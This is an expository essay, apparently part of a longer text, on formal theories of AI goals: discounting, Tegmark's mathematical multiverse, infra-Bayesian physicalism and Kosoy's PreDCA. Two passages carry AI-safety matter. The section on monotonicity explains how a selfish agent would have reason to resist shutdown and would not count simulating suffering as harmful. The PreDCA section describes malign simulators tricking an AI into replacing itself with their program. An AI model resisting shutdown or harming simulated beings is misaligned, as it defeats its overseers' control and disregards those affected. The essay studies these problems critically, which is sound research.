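The factor $\beta^t$ is supposed to make the agent care less about the future. With $\beta = 0.9$, a glider at step 1,000 is worth about $10^{-46}$ of a glider at step 0. But the universal prior also includes programs that run the same universe and print its history starting from step 1,000. If the instruction to skip the earlier steps takes 20 bits, such a program has about a millionth of the original program's weight. The glider at step 1,000 appears at step 0 of this program's output, so it counts for about a millionth of a glider at step 0 in the original. That is more than $10^{39}$ times as much as the designers intended.

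In general, if $K(s)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints the number $s$, the effective discount at step $t$ is roughly

$$D(t) = \sum_{s \le t} 2^{-K(s)}\, \beta^{\,t-s}.$$

Kosoy believes that $2^{-K(s)}$ falls more slowly than any computable function with a finite sum. A designer who chose a small $\beta$ to keep an agent short-sighted would therefore get one that still cared a great deal about the distant future. The agent would also care far more about a glider at step $10^{100}$ than about one at a typical step nearby, because $10^{100}$ has a short description and most steps near it don't. A reader saw no reason to care more about far-future times that happen to be easy to describe.

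The same reader pointed out that a program that prints a universe from step $10^{100}$ onwards still has to compute the earlier steps, and asked why only the printed bits should count. Any people who live and die during those steps are part of the program's run but not its output, so this program gives the agent no reason to care about them.

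## Preferences over all of mathematics

Kosoy's agent can care about gliders in any universe that a program can print, but there are mathematical objects that no program can print, and our universe might be one of them. Dai ends *Towards a New Decision Theory* by proposing to give the AI preferences over all mathematical structures, computable or not. The idea draws on the work of the physicist Max Tegmark, who sorts possible universes into four levels. The first three build on current physics. The fourth, the Level IV multiverse, contains every mathematical structure, and Tegmark hypothesizes that all of them exist physically.

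### Why a universe might be a structure

In *The Mathematical Universe* (2007), Tegmark assumes that an external reality exists independently of humans. A complete description of it would have to make sense to aliens or computers that share none of our concepts, so it couldn't rely on words like "particle" or "observation". That leaves only abstract entities and the relations between them, which Tegmark calls a mathematical structure.

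One of Tegmark's examples has two elements, 0 and 1, and an addition rule by which 1 + 1 = 0. Another has the elements "even" and "odd", where odd plus odd is even. If you replace 0 with "even" and 1 with "odd", every rule of the first becomes a rule of the second. Tegmark counts them as the same structure because only their labels differ. By the same reasoning, if our universe perfectly matches some structure, it is that structure. The structure never changes. It covers all of the universe's past and future, much as an execution history records a program's entire run.

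In *This review of Max Tegmark’s book also occurs infinitely often*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson finds it unobjectionable that the physical world matches a mathematical structure. He separates this from Tegmark's further claims that the world is that structure and that every other structure exists in the same sense. A designer needs only the first claim to describe our universe mathematically, but the further claims matter for deciding which other structures an AI should care about.

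If labels aren't part of a structure, a goal defined on structures can't depend on them. In the valve example, such a goal could favour the bedroom over the storeroom only if the structure also contained something that distinguished the rooms, such as the child.

### Preferences over sentences

Dai suggests representing the AI's preferences as a utility function over conjunctions of sentences in a formal set theory, a language that can express nearly all of mathematics. One sentence might state that a certain heating program reaches 18 degrees by its seventh step, and another that there are 25 primes below 100. A conjunction joins such sentences with "and". The utility function assigns a number to each conjunction.

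The AI would then try to optimise all of mathematics, but it could influence only the parts that depend logically on its output. An AI that wanted more primes below 100 could not change the fact that there are 25. The AI could influence the heating program if that program contained the AI's computation. As in Newcomb's problem, it would have to infer this dependence for itself, through reasoning or at least intuition.

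Dai gives two reasons for making Level IV the default: nobody can rule out that all mathematical structures exist physically, and people may care about some structures directly, whether or not they exist physically.

In 2014, Scott Garrabrant illustrated the second reason with an imaginary conversation. Researchers simulate a Game of Life in which creatures have evolved and built a civilisation, and one of them has worked out how to destroy it. One speaker hopes the creatures survive. The other replies that the researchers have cancelled the project, so nobody will compute what happens. The first speaker still hopes the creatures survive, because the rules and the starting pattern determine what happens whether or not anyone computes it.

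Nesov argued that a designer can't assume in advance what a preference is about. He came to think that logical theories were a more natural way to describe what follows from a decision, though he had once supposed, as Dai did, that any preference could be stated in terms of how programs run. A preference stated in such a theory may be hard to translate into a preference about programs, and there may be no algorithm for finding a translation. So a designer who converts a goal into a list of programs before switching the AI on could lose part of the goal. Nesov also thought that evolution had only imperfectly limited people's concern to real things, so that they care very slightly about what happens in Middle-earth.

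A critic in the same discussion feared that preferences about infinite abstractions would add every problem in the philosophy of mathematics to the problems of ethics. The continuum hypothesis, for example, states that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers and smaller than the set of real numbers. Suppose the AI values one plan at 10 if the hypothesis is true and 0 if it is false, and another at 4 either way. It should choose the first plan if the probability of the hypothesis is above 0.4. But the standard axioms neither prove nor refute the hypothesis, and some mathematicians doubt that it is either true or false.

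The critic also asked why human goals, which evolved where there was one clear reality, should have a unique extension to all of mathematics. Nesov replied that people can think about much more than the real world, and that designers have to work with the values evolution produced, not the ones it was "supposed" to produce. This reply is a good reason not to restrict the goal to the physical world without checking, but it doesn't help a designer choose between two extensions that agree about everything people have ever had to decide.

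### Weighing infinitely many structures

If an AI adds up utility across structures, each structure needs a weight. The weights can't all be equal, because infinitely many equal weights add up to either zero or infinity. They can't all be positive either. If the weights add up to 1, at most 10 structures can have a weight of 1/10 or more, at most 100 can have 1/100 or more, and so on. The structures with positive weight can therefore be numbered 1, 2, 3, .... There are too many structures to number this way, since each real number can define a different one, so almost all of them get zero weight.

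Tegmark proposes that only computable and decidable structures exist, partly because this eases the problem of weights. Each of these structures has a finite description, so we can list them all and give them smaller and smaller weights, but someone still has to choose the weights.

In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), Dai considers what such weights could mean. If only one possible world is real, a world's weight could be the probability that it is the real one, but nobody knows anything about the process that made one world real, so there is no basis for the numbers. If all worlds are real, the weight could be the probability of being in that one. However, someone who hasn't observed anything has no reason to expect to be in one world rather than another, and equal weights are impossible. If some worlds are more real than others, the weight could be how real a world is, but it seems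 arbitrary which worlds are more real.

Dai leaned towards a different reading, in which all worlds are real and the weights express how much someone cares about each. These weights are arbitrary too, but people may be entitled to arbitrary values.

Some people still defend the view that some worlds are more real than others. According to *Tegmark's Mathematical Universe Defeats Most Proofs Of God's Existence*, every possible mathematical object exists but simpler ones exist more, so most conscious beings live in universes with short laws. In *Highlights From The Comments On Tegmark's Mathematical Universe*, Nevin Climenhaga objects that the theory predicts most observers would be Boltzmann brains, which are minds that form in random fluctuations, usually with false memories of a past. Short laws alone don't prevent this, because a universe with very simple laws could last long enough to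 produce more of these minds than ordinary ones.

In the discussion of *Anatomy of Multiversal Utility Functions*, Kosoy used the same worry to defend her weights. She argued that without a penalty for faraway places, Boltzmann brains would dominate her agent's utility. The universal prior penalizes these places because a typical one takes many bits to specify.

### Caring more about simple worlds

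In Garrabrant's conversation, the speaker who cares about the creatures then learns that the rules of their universe are much more complicated than those of the Game of Life and take millions of bits to describe. The speaker still hopes they survive, "but not nearly as much". Garrabrant believed that every structure exists and that none exists more than another. People who care more about simple worlds will nevertheless prepare mainly for what happens in those worlds, so they act just like people who think simple worlds are more probable.

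One objection to giving simpler universes more weight is that it is unfair to people whose physics is complicated. Dai replied that treating everyone equally can give similar weights. In Dai's proposal, a universal machine reads its program from an infinite tape of bits, and every possible tape gets equal concern. A program ignores the bits after its end, so a short program runs on a larger share of the tapes than a long one. Each copy of a person counts the same, but people in simple universes have more copies. The number of copies still depends on the choice of machine.

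Another participant liked simple worlds but was willing to call a world "pretty simple" even if it contained one obviously lawless event. This is a problem for using the universal prior to measure how much to care about each world. Suppose a world is exactly like ours except for a single miracle that takes 1,000 bits to describe. The prior gives that world a weight lower than ours by a factor of $2^{1000}$, or about $10^{301}$. This seems reasonable for a probability, since nobody should expect that particular miracle, but if the weight measures concern, the people who saw the miracle matter $10^{301}$ times less than their counterparts who didn't.

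Another critic argued that the same reasoning could be used to defend any theory. Someone who believes that a teapot orbits the Sun between Mars and Jupiter could claim to care more about the copies of themselves who live in solar systems with such a teapot. Garrabrant agreed that this position was not objectively different from his own, although simple worlds did matter more from his point of view.

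The critic then imagined two groups whose weights lead them to expect different results from a particle collider. When the result comes in, the group that expected something else can say that it never made a prediction and only cared more about the worlds where the result was different. So no experiment could show that anyone's weights were wrong. This seems to me the view's most serious problem for designers, who want a way to find out whether they have given an AI bad weights.

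Dai doubted that the universal prior measures how much to care about each universe. In the exchange with Kosoy, Dai suggested that it may only limit how much a being of finite complexity can care. If a program of $K$ bits computes a person's weight $w(x)$ for each universe $x$, and $m(x)$ is the weight under the universal prior, then, up to a constant,

$$w(x) \le 2^{K}\, m(x).$$

This limit is loose. For a $K$ of only 1,000 bits, a person could give some universe $10^{301}$ times its weight under the universal prior, and describing a person's values may take far more bits. There is also no lower limit, so the person could ignore any universe completely.

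### Only the product of weight and utility

Kosoy answered that the question is easier if only the product of weight and utility has meaning, a view she credited to "Coscott", the name Garrabrant used. In the earlier example of chocolate in two worlds, different pairs of weights and utilities led to the same choices because their products were the same. On this view, switching universal machines just means switching utility functions.

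The universal prior still has some influence because Kosoy requires utility to be bounded, and bounded utility can't grow enough to offset weights that shrink towards zero. If utility must also be computable, it can't cancel the extra weight of places with short descriptions, because no program can calculate the length of the shortest description for every place.

Designers who ask people separately how probable a world is and how much they care about it may count the same consideration twice. Suppose people favour the simpler of two worlds by a factor of 1,024 in both answers, for the same reason. Multiplying the answers would then favour it by a factor of about a million. When someone raised this with Garrabrant, he said that if he learned of an objective measure, he would replace his own with it rather than multiply the two.

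David Matolcsi's *Probabilities are not the right concept* uses the Sleeping Beauty problem to test whether bets can separate probability from value. Researchers toss a fair coin and wake Beauty once if it lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and a drug makes her forget each waking. Each time she wakes, she chooses between getting a chocolate if the coin landed heads and getting one with probability $p$. Her probability of heads is the $p$ at which she is indifferent between the two options.

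If two forgotten chocolates are worth twice as much as one, the bet on heads is worth 1/2 and the other is worth $p/2 + p$, so $p$ is 1/3. If eating the same chocolate twice and forgetting it is worth no more than eating it once, she needs

$$\tfrac12 = \tfrac12\,p + \tfrac12\,\bigl[1-(1-p)^2\bigr],$$

which gives a $p$ of about 0.382. Her "probability" therefore depends on how she values repeated experiences.

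Matolcsi also considers a bet whose prize is a happy planet somewhere far away. Such a bet works for questions about rain or inflation, but not for Level IV, because if every structure exists, the happy planet exists whoever wins. For questions like this, Matolcsi declines to give a probability and asks what decision depends on the answer.

### A supposed halting oracle

The universal prior leaves out uncomputable universes. Dai suggested to Kosoy replacing the universal machine with an oracle machine, which can look up the answers to some uncomputable problem. That would make the agent care about some uncomputable structures, but Dai didn't know how to make it care about all of them.

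Matolcsi retells Dai's example of a trustworthy alien civilisation that announces it has a halting oracle. An agent that considers only computable universes assigns this claim zero probability, and no evidence can change that.

Kosoy considered an alien artifact that outputs 1 if a program halts and 0 if it doesn't, and whose output is right whenever people can check it with a proof in ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory. She held that the simplest explanation is that the artifact's answers follow ZFC proofs, not that it is an oracle. Dai asked what she would think if it also answered promptly and sensibly where ZFC gives no answer, and she replied that she would conclude it used a stronger theory. Dai objected that any formal theory fails to give an answer for some programs, while this artifact always gives one, so with enough tests people could rule out every simple theory, and a true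 oracle should become more and more likely.

Kosoy then changed her argument. Call an infinite sequence $x$ testable if some program can read any infinite sequence and produce a series of probabilities that approaches 1 if the sequence is $x$ and 0 otherwise. She stated that every testable sequence is computable. This holds because the probabilities for $x$ stay above one half after some step $N$, while those for any other sequence eventually stay below it. A program with $N$ built in can therefore run the test on all possible beginnings and discard any that gets a probability below one half after step $N$. After finitely many steps, it will have discarded every beginning with the wrong first bit, and it can find the remaining bits in the same way.

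A halting oracle's complete list of answers is uncomputable, so no such test can confirm that a device is one. But the test would have to rule out even a device whose only mistake is on the trillionth question, which is more than someone needs when deciding whether to trust the next answer. The theorem also concerns what an agent can confirm, whereas Dai was asking what an agent should care about.

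Kosoy said that only computable objects exist at the fundamental level, and that uncomputable ones are imaginary structures that arise when people manipulate symbols. Dai replied that many mathematicians seem to think they are studying real things. Dai also pointed out that an AI must sometimes decide whether to search for a fast solution to a hard problem without knowing whether the search will ever end. Kosoy answered that, with the kind of utility function she requires, the AI only has to judge whether the search will succeed within some finite time, because a later success wouldn't justify the search.

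Kosoy and Dai agreed that an AI built on formal assumptions may be unable to reason in every way that people can. Kosoy thought some loss was inevitable, but Dai wanted much stronger arguments before building in an assumption that the AI might never be able to abandon.

### Wyeth and Dai on superintelligence

In 2025, Cole Wyeth and Dai debated whether a superintelligence would take the Level IV multiverse seriously. Wyeth saw no direct reason to believe in it. Agents think about many computable universes to succeed in the real one, and he suspected that people were mistaking this feature of their own reasoning for a feature of the world. He also doubted that any practical agent could form preferences over all of mathematics. If an agent did, he expected it to be outcompeted in our universe by agents that cared only about our universe, so he thought those were the agents to worry about. But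 a prediction about which AIs will gain power doesn't tell designers what their own AI should care about.

Dai's argument needed only a modest probability that people should care about the whole multiverse. There is some chance of this if the multiverse might be real, or might be something people can care about, and if people are very unsure what they should value. Designers therefore have to work out what caring about all of it would involve, even if they later give the answer little weight.

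Dai also argued that the whole multiverse may be simpler than any one universe in it, because a short program can run every possible program by doing a few steps of each in turn. Wyeth replied that a description of our situation must also specify where in the multiverse we are. Similarly, a short program can list every 1,000-digit number, but picking out a typical one takes about 3,320 bits, as many as writing it down directly.

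Wyeth put the probability that our universe is something like such a program, or belongs to an infinite mathematical multiverse, at about 33 per cent. He also estimated the probability that taking this idea seriously is a philosophical mistake that a superintelligence would recognise. That probability can be at most about 67 per cent, because taking the idea seriously is not a mistake if the idea is true, and Wyeth put it near that maximum.

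Dai asked why it was so high when nobody had even outlined the argument a superintelligence would use. Wyeth thought Dai's reasoning was circular, because the program that runs everything is simple only by a standard that already uses program length. Dai answered that an infinite collection can be simpler than its members by any formal standard that doesn't penalise size, and that our universe is so large that such a penalty seems unlikely.

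They also disagreed about the evidence from physics. Dai saw nothing in the universe that looked uncomputable. Wyeth pointed out that physicists don't yet have a correct theory of everything, computable or not. Theories that people can write down and use for predictions tend to be computable even if the universe isn't, and measurements that look random could follow an uncomputable pattern that nobody can distinguish from coin tosses.

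Wyeth was willing to trust the universal prior's predictions without believing that its programs are real worlds. Wyeth and Hutter's two interpretations of a program that stops making predictions differ on the same point. Under the death interpretation, the program is a world that has ended, while under the ignorance interpretation it is only a source of predictions that has run out.

By the end of the exchange, Wyeth thought a superintelligence should take the multiverse seriously if our universe is a typical computable one, which he still put at about 33 per cent. He said the discussion was beginning to move his intuitions towards Dai's. He had already accepted that people, with their limited understanding of philosophy, should probably give the multiverse some weight for now.

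An updateless agent keeps the weights it starts with, so designers who build a superintelligence this way can't leave the question to it. Wyeth suggested that an agent should instead make its commitments when it already knows the basic facts about our universe. It would then have far fewer structures to weigh, but its designers would have to decide which facts count as basic.

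## Preferences about which computations the universe runs

Dai wanted a goal that could cover all of mathematics, while Wyeth expected successful agents to care only about our universe. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy and Alexander Appel published in 2021, combines parts of both views. Its agents care about mathematical facts, namely which programs run and what they output, but they count only the programs that the physical universe runs. A goal about warm bedrooms, diamonds or happy people must therefore be translated into a goal about computations.

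The theory began as an answer to a problem with agents like AIXI, whose hypotheses must predict the agent's own inputs. The laws of physics describe fields and particles, not the pixels of one camera, so each hypothesis also needs a bridge rule to convert one into the other. In the 2022 podcast episode *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy described a consequence to the host, Daniel Filan. Suppose someone throws a towel over the camera and every pixel goes black. The agent might then take seriously the hypothesis that a constant of nature changes whenever all the pixels are black. This hypothesis is only slightly longer than ordinary physics, because "all black" is easy to describe in terms of pixels. A physicist would dismiss it, since the laws of physics don't refer to any particular camera.

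### Choosing for the worst case

Kosoy and Appel replace the agent's single probability distribution with a set of distributions. The agent evaluates each plan by its highest expected loss under any distribution in the set.

Suppose a heating controller can heat a bedroom at a loss of 3. Leaving the heating off gives a loss of 0 if the flat below is heated tonight and 10 if it isn't. With no information about the neighbours, the controller's set contains every probability from 0 to 1 that the flat below is heated. The worst expected loss from leaving the heating off is then 10, so the controller heats the bedroom. If information about the neighbours limits the set to probabilities of at least 0.8, the worst expected loss is 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the controller leaves the heating off.

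Averaging the distributions produces a single distribution, which may be wrong. Kosoy's example is a sequence in which the even-numbered bits follow a learnable pattern and the odd-numbered ones don't. An agent that treats the odd bits as fair coin tosses, when only a third of them are ones, may fail to learn the pattern in the even bits. An agent with a set of distributions can avoid making assumptions about the odd bits. As long as the true environment is in the set, the agent's expected loss is no greater than it calculated. This matters for an embedded agent because it is too small to contain an exact model of its world.

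### A record of what the universe has computed

Take a finite list of programs, each with a finite number of possible outputs. A computational universe, $y$, assigns one output to every program on the list, and $\Gamma$ is the set of all such assignments. Two programs that each output 0 or 1 give four computational universes. Only one of them is correct, but the agent may not know which. (Programs that never stop also get an output. It's fictitious, but no observation can ever contradict it.)

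A subset $\alpha$ of $\Gamma$ can record what the universe has computed. It contains the assignments compatible with everything that physically happens. If every assignment in $\alpha$ gives 63 for 7 × 9, the universe has computed 7 × 9. If one gives 16 and another gives 42, nothing in the universe can depend on the answer, so nobody has entered 7 × 9 on a working calculator or laid out 63 tiles in a 7 by 9 grid.

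A smaller $\alpha$ therefore means that the universe has computed more. The record can also be partial. With two programs, $\alpha = \{(0,0), (1,1)\}$ records that their outputs match without recording either output.

The agent's loss function $L(y, \alpha)$ takes the true outputs $y$ and the record $\alpha$, where $y$ must belong to $\alpha$, and is not defined in terms of atoms or quantum fields. Each hypothesis is a joint belief about $\Gamma$ and its own set $\Phi$ of possible physical states, described in whatever terms suit its physics. An agent can therefore switch from a theory of atoms to one of quantum fields without changing its loss function, which is how the theory avoids de Blanc's ontological crises. But the agent needs a way to get from beliefs about physics to beliefs about $\alpha$.

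### The bridge transform

Under the bridge transform, the universe runs a program if a different output from that program would make the physical world look different.

Formally, a hypothesis $\Theta$ is a set of contributions, which are like probability distributions except that their weights may add up to less than 1. Whenever $\Theta$ contains a contribution, it also contains every smaller one, down to zero. The bridge transform of $\Theta$ is a set of contributions over triples $(y, \alpha, x)$, where $x$ is a physical state. A contribution belongs to it if it passes two tests:

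1. It gives weight only to triples in which $y$ belongs to $\alpha$.
2. Take any function $s$ from $\Gamma$ to $\Gamma$, replace each $y$ with $s(y)$, discard the triples in which $s(y)$ is not in $\alpha$, and then ignore $\alpha$. The result must belong to $\Theta$.

The second test means that if the record leaves an output open, the hypothesis must allow the same physical state with that output.

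Suppose a single program outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp is lit exactly when the output is 1. The agent does not know the output, so $\Theta$ contains every distribution over "0 and dark" and "1 and lit". The triple $(0, \{0,1\}, \text{dark})$, whose record allows both outputs, fails the test because changing the output to 1 gives "1 and dark", which the hypothesis excludes. The triple $(0, \{0\}, \text{dark})$ passes. Changing its output to 1 takes it outside the record, so the test discards it and leaves zero, which $\Theta$ always contains. Only the true output can remain in the record, so the universe runs the program.

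Now suppose the lamp is broken and always dark. The triple $(0, \{0,1\}, \text{dark})$ passes, because "1 and dark" is now possible. But $(0, \{0\}, \text{dark})$ still passes too, so the transform leaves open whether the program ran.

In an intermediate case, the lamp lights up with probability 0.9 when the output is 1 and 0.2 when it is 0. The two distributions overlap by 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3, so the probability that the program did not run is at most 0.3.

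This works only if the agent is uncertain about the output. If it is sure the output is 0, "1 and dark" is impossible even with a broken lamp, so the program counts as run. Kosoy says with a single probability distribution, more or less every program would always count as running. This is why the theory needs sets of distributions.

### Does a rock run every program?

Philosophers had long worried that there might be no useful answer to which programs a physical system runs. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a simple kind of computer with a fixed number of states. A rock passes through a series of physical states, and someone can always label them as the successive steps of a program. David Chalmers and others replied that a system implements a program only if it would also have taken the right steps in circumstances that didn't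 occur.

The bridge transform similarly requires physical states to depend on a program's output before concluding that the program runs. Labelling a rock's states doesn't create that dependence, so the rock gives no reason to conclude that the program runs. However, the original transform can't rule out that the program runs, just as it can't with the broken lamp.

Kosoy and Appel suggest that there could be an objective answer to which computations the universe runs. The answer may still seem to depend on what the agent believes, since any fact that a hypothesis takes for granted counts as computed. But an agent that has learned a fact is part of the physical universe, so the universe now contains a record of that fact in the agent's memory. A second agent that knows the first one is rational should therefore agree that the universe computes the fact. Kosoy and Appel have not turned this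 argument into a theorem.

### Finding the agent, and its copies

The agent locates itself in a universe by looking for its own source code. Let $G(h)$ be the output of its program after a history $h$ of actions and observations. Suppose the agent is about to enter a room and wants to know whether a hypothesis predicts that the room will be red. It takes $h$ to be its history so far followed by the sight of a red room, and considers two possibilities, that $G(h)$ is to raise the left hand and that $G(h)$ is to raise the right. If the physical world differs between them, the universe runs the program with a red room as input, and the hypothesis predicts that the agent will see one. This test replaces the bridge rule for the agent's camera.

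The theory defines whether the universe runs a program on a given input, but not how many times, so the number of copies doesn't matter. Kosoy asked Filan to imagine an AI running on two servers in different rooms, then on two servers side by side, then on a single machine that calculates every byte twice to catch errors. At some point it becomes unclear whether there are two copies or one, and a computer with thicker wires surely doesn't contain more of the AI.

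To choose a policy $\pi$, the agent applies the bridge transform to each hypothesis, drops the physical states, and mixes the results according to its prior. Let $B_\pi$ be the set of contributions in this mixture that are consistent with $\pi$. The agent picks the policy with the lowest

$$\text{Loss}(\pi) = \max_{\theta \in B_\pi} \sum_{(y,\alpha)} \theta(y, \alpha)\, L(y, \alpha).$$

This resembles UDT, with one restriction. Dai's agent controls every run of $S$, including runs that somebody starts with invented memories. Kosoy and Appel's agent takes responsibility for its action after a history only if the universe has also run the agent on every earlier part of that history. Without this restriction, the agent could never trust its memory, and it couldn't learn.

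### Gliders, diamonds and people as computations

A selfish agent's loss function refers to its own program. For example, the loss might be low if the universe runs that program with the experience of a warm bath as input. For an agent that wants gliders, the loss function refers to the program that updates the Game of Life. The agent counts part of a game only if the universe has computed every cell in that part and all the earlier cells that could have affected them. It uses the best qualifying part and assumes the worst about the rest of the game, so a second, worse game doesn't change the loss. Kosoy's 2015 proposal instead counted every program that printed a game in the right format.

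For diamonds, the designers choose a physical theory in which they can define diamond, and the loss function refers to programs that simulate this theory. Kosoy and Appel expect human values to work in much the same way, with a "theory of people" in place of the physics. This theory would resemble the innate model Kosoy described in 2015. They weren't sure how to handle a theory that involves chance.

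The choice of theory could matter a great deal. Suppose the designers define diamond in a version of quantum mechanics that is only approximately true. A computer simulation can follow this theory exactly, but a real diamond follows the true laws of physics. Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that the computations physics depends on may or may not include the ones relevant to diamond. If they don't, the agent gets no credit for real diamonds and has a reason to build computers that simulate diamonds.

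### Why running more programs is never worse

With the broken lamp, the original transform still left open the possibility that the program ran. Because the agent plans for the worst case, this possibility prevents it from acting on a preference that a program not run.

Suppose a computer simulates a person in pain. The designers assign a loss of 10 if the universe runs this program and 0 if it doesn't, and the agent can switch the computer off. If the agent leaves the computer on, the loss is 10. If it switches the computer off, the program may still be running somewhere else, so the worst case is also 10. The agent therefore sees no benefit in switching the computer off, and leaves it on if switching it off adds any other loss. This problem doesn't arise for a program that the designers like. If running it reduces the loss from 10 to 0, the worst case is 0 with the computer on and 10 with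 it off, so the agent runs it.

In effect, the agent can only have preferences that satisfy

$$L(y, \alpha') \le L(y, \alpha) \quad \text{whenever } \alpha' \subseteq \alpha.$$

Kosoy and Appel's monotonicity principle is, roughly, that running more programs can never make things worse. Suppose an agent can have only two experiences, seeing a red room and seeing a green room. It may prefer red to green, but it must rank having neither experience as the worst outcome and having both as the best.

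The principle conflicts with what most people want. It makes the destruction of everything the worst possible outcome, and it never counts adding a separate world full of suffering as a loss. A selfish agent must regard its own death as the worst outcome, which gives it a reason to resist being shut down. It also can never regard extra copies of itself as bad for it.

Kosoy and Appel accepted that an agent can't be certain a program isn't running, because a more detailed description of physics can reveal computations that a rougher one missed. Kosoy told Filan, for example, that something beneath quantum fields might encode many suffering people, and that no observation so far would reveal it.

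They considered several ways to accept the principle. People may not be perfect physicalists, since they took centuries to stop regarding their own minds as special. Someone who prefers death to a terrible life might have a prior that gives heavy weight to an afterlife, so that dying doesn't look like the worst case. Or perhaps we should accept the principle's strange consequences. They also argued that an AI with a monotonic version of its user's goal would usually do well, and would go wrong mainly when choosing between destruction and something worse, or when creating several separate worlds. For example, an AI seeking a compromise between Alice and Bob might give each a world of their own, even if Alice's contained a horribly mistreated copy of Bob.

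This is not very reassuring, because an AI that never counts an extra computation as harmful would not object to simulating suffering people in detail while it worked out a plan.

### Ogren's conservative transform

In 2025 Marcus Ogren published definitions and proofs for a new transform that Kosoy had devised. The conservative bridge transform assumes that a program doesn't run unless the hypothesis contains a reason why it must. It starts with the original transform's output and keeps only the contributions whose records are as large as possible. It then adds what is needed to make the result a consistent hypothesis again. The lamp shows the difference:

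| Lamp | Records under the original transform | Records under the conservative transform |
|---|---|---|
| Lights up exactly when the output is 1 | Only the true output | Only the true output |
| Broken | Both outputs, or only the true one | Both outputs |

The agent can now prevent the simulated pain by switching the computer off, because the loss is then 0. Monotonicity no longer holds, and a selfish agent no longer has to judge its situation by its best-off copy.

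Ogren's hypotheses still have to follow some rules. One is that if a program has only two possible outputs, and its output determines whether a second program runs, the first program must run. For example, a controller that starts a simulation only when a calculation returns 1 can't do so unless the universe performs the calculation.

The conservative transform has a drawback that the original doesn't. Extra information can add possibilities, where one would expect it to narrow them down. Consider an agent that knows nothing about a program's output or about how it relates to physics. The original transform allows everything. Under the conservative transform, the agent concludes with certainty, despite having no evidence, that computations and physics are unconnected, so the program doesn't run. If the agent then learns that the output is 1, the program counts as run, which the agent had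 ruled out.

Kosoy thinks an agent can learn that a program is running but can never confidently learn that one isn't. So although the change lets a designer give an agent the goal of ending simulated suffering, the agent may have no reliable way to find out whether it has succeeded.

Quantum mechanics raises the question of which versions of a person exist. In 2022 Kosoy thought infra-Bayesian physicalism implied a single universe in which every measurable quantity has a definite value. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* treats the agent and its surroundings as one quantum system, and uses the bridge transform to work out which copies of the agent the universe runs and what those copies observe. Two of the paper's claims turned out to be false, and it now describes the result as a form of many-worlds interpretation. Several of its proofs use monotonicity, so researchers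 would have to check whether those proofs still work with the conservative transform.

### What it takes for two agents to want the same thing

AIXI receives its rewards as part of its input. A person and a robot have different senses and different ways of acting, so it isn't clear what it would mean for them to have the same reward function. In Kosoy's theory, every loss function takes the same arguments, $y$ and $\alpha$, so two agents have the same goal if their loss functions are equal. A designer could in principle copy a person's loss function into a machine with a completely different body.

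This translation is faithful only if everything the designers value is a fact about computations, so that the value they place on a world depends only on $y$ and $\alpha$. If they value two worlds that run the same programs differently, no loss function in this theory can represent their preference. For example, a loss function can't distinguish a classical universe that contains a simulation of a quantum world from a quantum universe that contains a simulation of a classical one, if both run the same programs. It also can't represent a preference for chairs if physics is classical but sofas if it is quantum. Kosoy told Filan that some people may find it liberating not to care whether they live in a simulation. But a parent who wants their child to be safe may care very much whether the safe child is their own or a perfect simulation.

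The designers must also accept that exact repetition has no value. If a universe already runs a happy life, running the same life again changes neither $y$ nor $\alpha$. Many people would agree that a backup computer running the same life adds no value, but fewer would say that about a duplicate planet full of people.

Designers also need to be careful when copying selfish goals. If Alice's goal is "my own program should run with pleasant inputs," an AI given the same instruction would care about its own program instead of hers. The designers would have to replace "my own program" with a reference to Alice's program before copying her goal.

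Kosoy has proposed renaming the theory Formal Computational Realism. She thinks it could count as a rejection of physicalism, because a physical theory has no meaning in this framework without beliefs about what programs output.

### PreDCA: finding the user and the user's goal

Nobody can write down a person's loss function by hand, so some proposals define the goal by what a person would answer. Kosoy's PreDCA (Precursor Detection, Classification and Assistance) instead has the AI find people among the programs the universe runs and infer what they want.

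First, the AI looks for its precursors, the agents that could have prevented it from existing. A programmer is a precursor because she would not have switched the AI on under some other policy. The definition fails if a hypothesis already implies that she switched it on, because supposing that she didn't would contradict the hypothesis. Kosoy suggests also checking less detailed hypotheses that don't specify whether she did.

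Next, the AI classifies the precursors as benign (people), irrelevant (animals and earlier AIs) or malign. The malign class exists because of a worry about simulations. A civilisation in another universe might simulate our AI and make the simulation easy to find in its own physics. This could shorten the bridge rules by perhaps 100 bits, which would make the simulation $2^{100}$ times as probable to an agent like AIXI. The simulators could predict everything correctly until the AI trusted them, then trick it into doing something irreversible, such as replacing itself with their program. PreDCA discards any hypothesis in which the AI has a malign precursor.

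Finally, the AI infers the utility functions of its human precursors, combines them and acts on the result. It gains nothing by later manipulating people into wanting something else, because only the people as they were beforehand count as precursors.

To infer a utility function $U$ from a program, PreDCA asks how hard it would be to do as well by chance. Let $G^*$ be the policy the program actually follows, $\xi$ a distribution over random policies, and $K(U)$ the length in bits of the shortest description of $U$. The score of $U$ is

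$$\frac{2^{-K(U)}}{\Pr_{\pi \sim \xi}\,[\,U(\pi) \ge U(G^*)\,]}.$$

Suppose a person makes 500 yes-or-no decisions about the heating, and a random policy drawn from $\xi$ makes each decision by tossing a fair coin. The goal "keep the bedroom warm" takes 20 bits to describe, and one random policy in $2^{30}$ achieves it at least as well as the person does, so the goal's score is $2^{30-20} = 1{,}024$. The goal "make exactly these 500 decisions" fits the person's behavior perfectly, and a random policy achieves it with probability $2^{-500}$, but it takes about 500 bits to describe, so its score is only about 1. The simpler goal scores higher even though the person doesn't pursue it perfectly.

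An AI using this score can also mistake a habit for a wish. If the person always forgets the heating on Sundays, the goal "keep the bedroom warm except on Sundays" might take 35 bits, and only one random policy in $2^{50}$ might achieve it as well as the person does. That goal would score $2^{15}$, or 32,768, so the AI would conclude that the person wants to be cold on Sundays. Kosoy acknowledges that an imperfect agent's utility function is somewhat ambiguous, and suggests settling the ambiguity arbitrarily or by a cautious rule. Neither would help here, because the wrong goal scores clearly higher than the right one.

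Oesterheld (2016) raised a similar question for a moral theory that aims to satisfy preferences. In a world with no boundary between agents and their environment, a theorist has to decide which objects matter morally and what utility function each one has.

### Narrowing the search to one user

Every human ancestor of the programmer is also a precursor, so Kosoy added a way to pick out the user. It measures how much a random action by the AI would reveal about what another agent observes soon afterwards, and how much a random action by that agent would reveal about what the AI soon observes. Both measures are high for the user, who sees nearly everything the AI displays and whose typing soon reaches the AI. Someone in a distant city would affect the AI, and be affected by it, only later or not at all.

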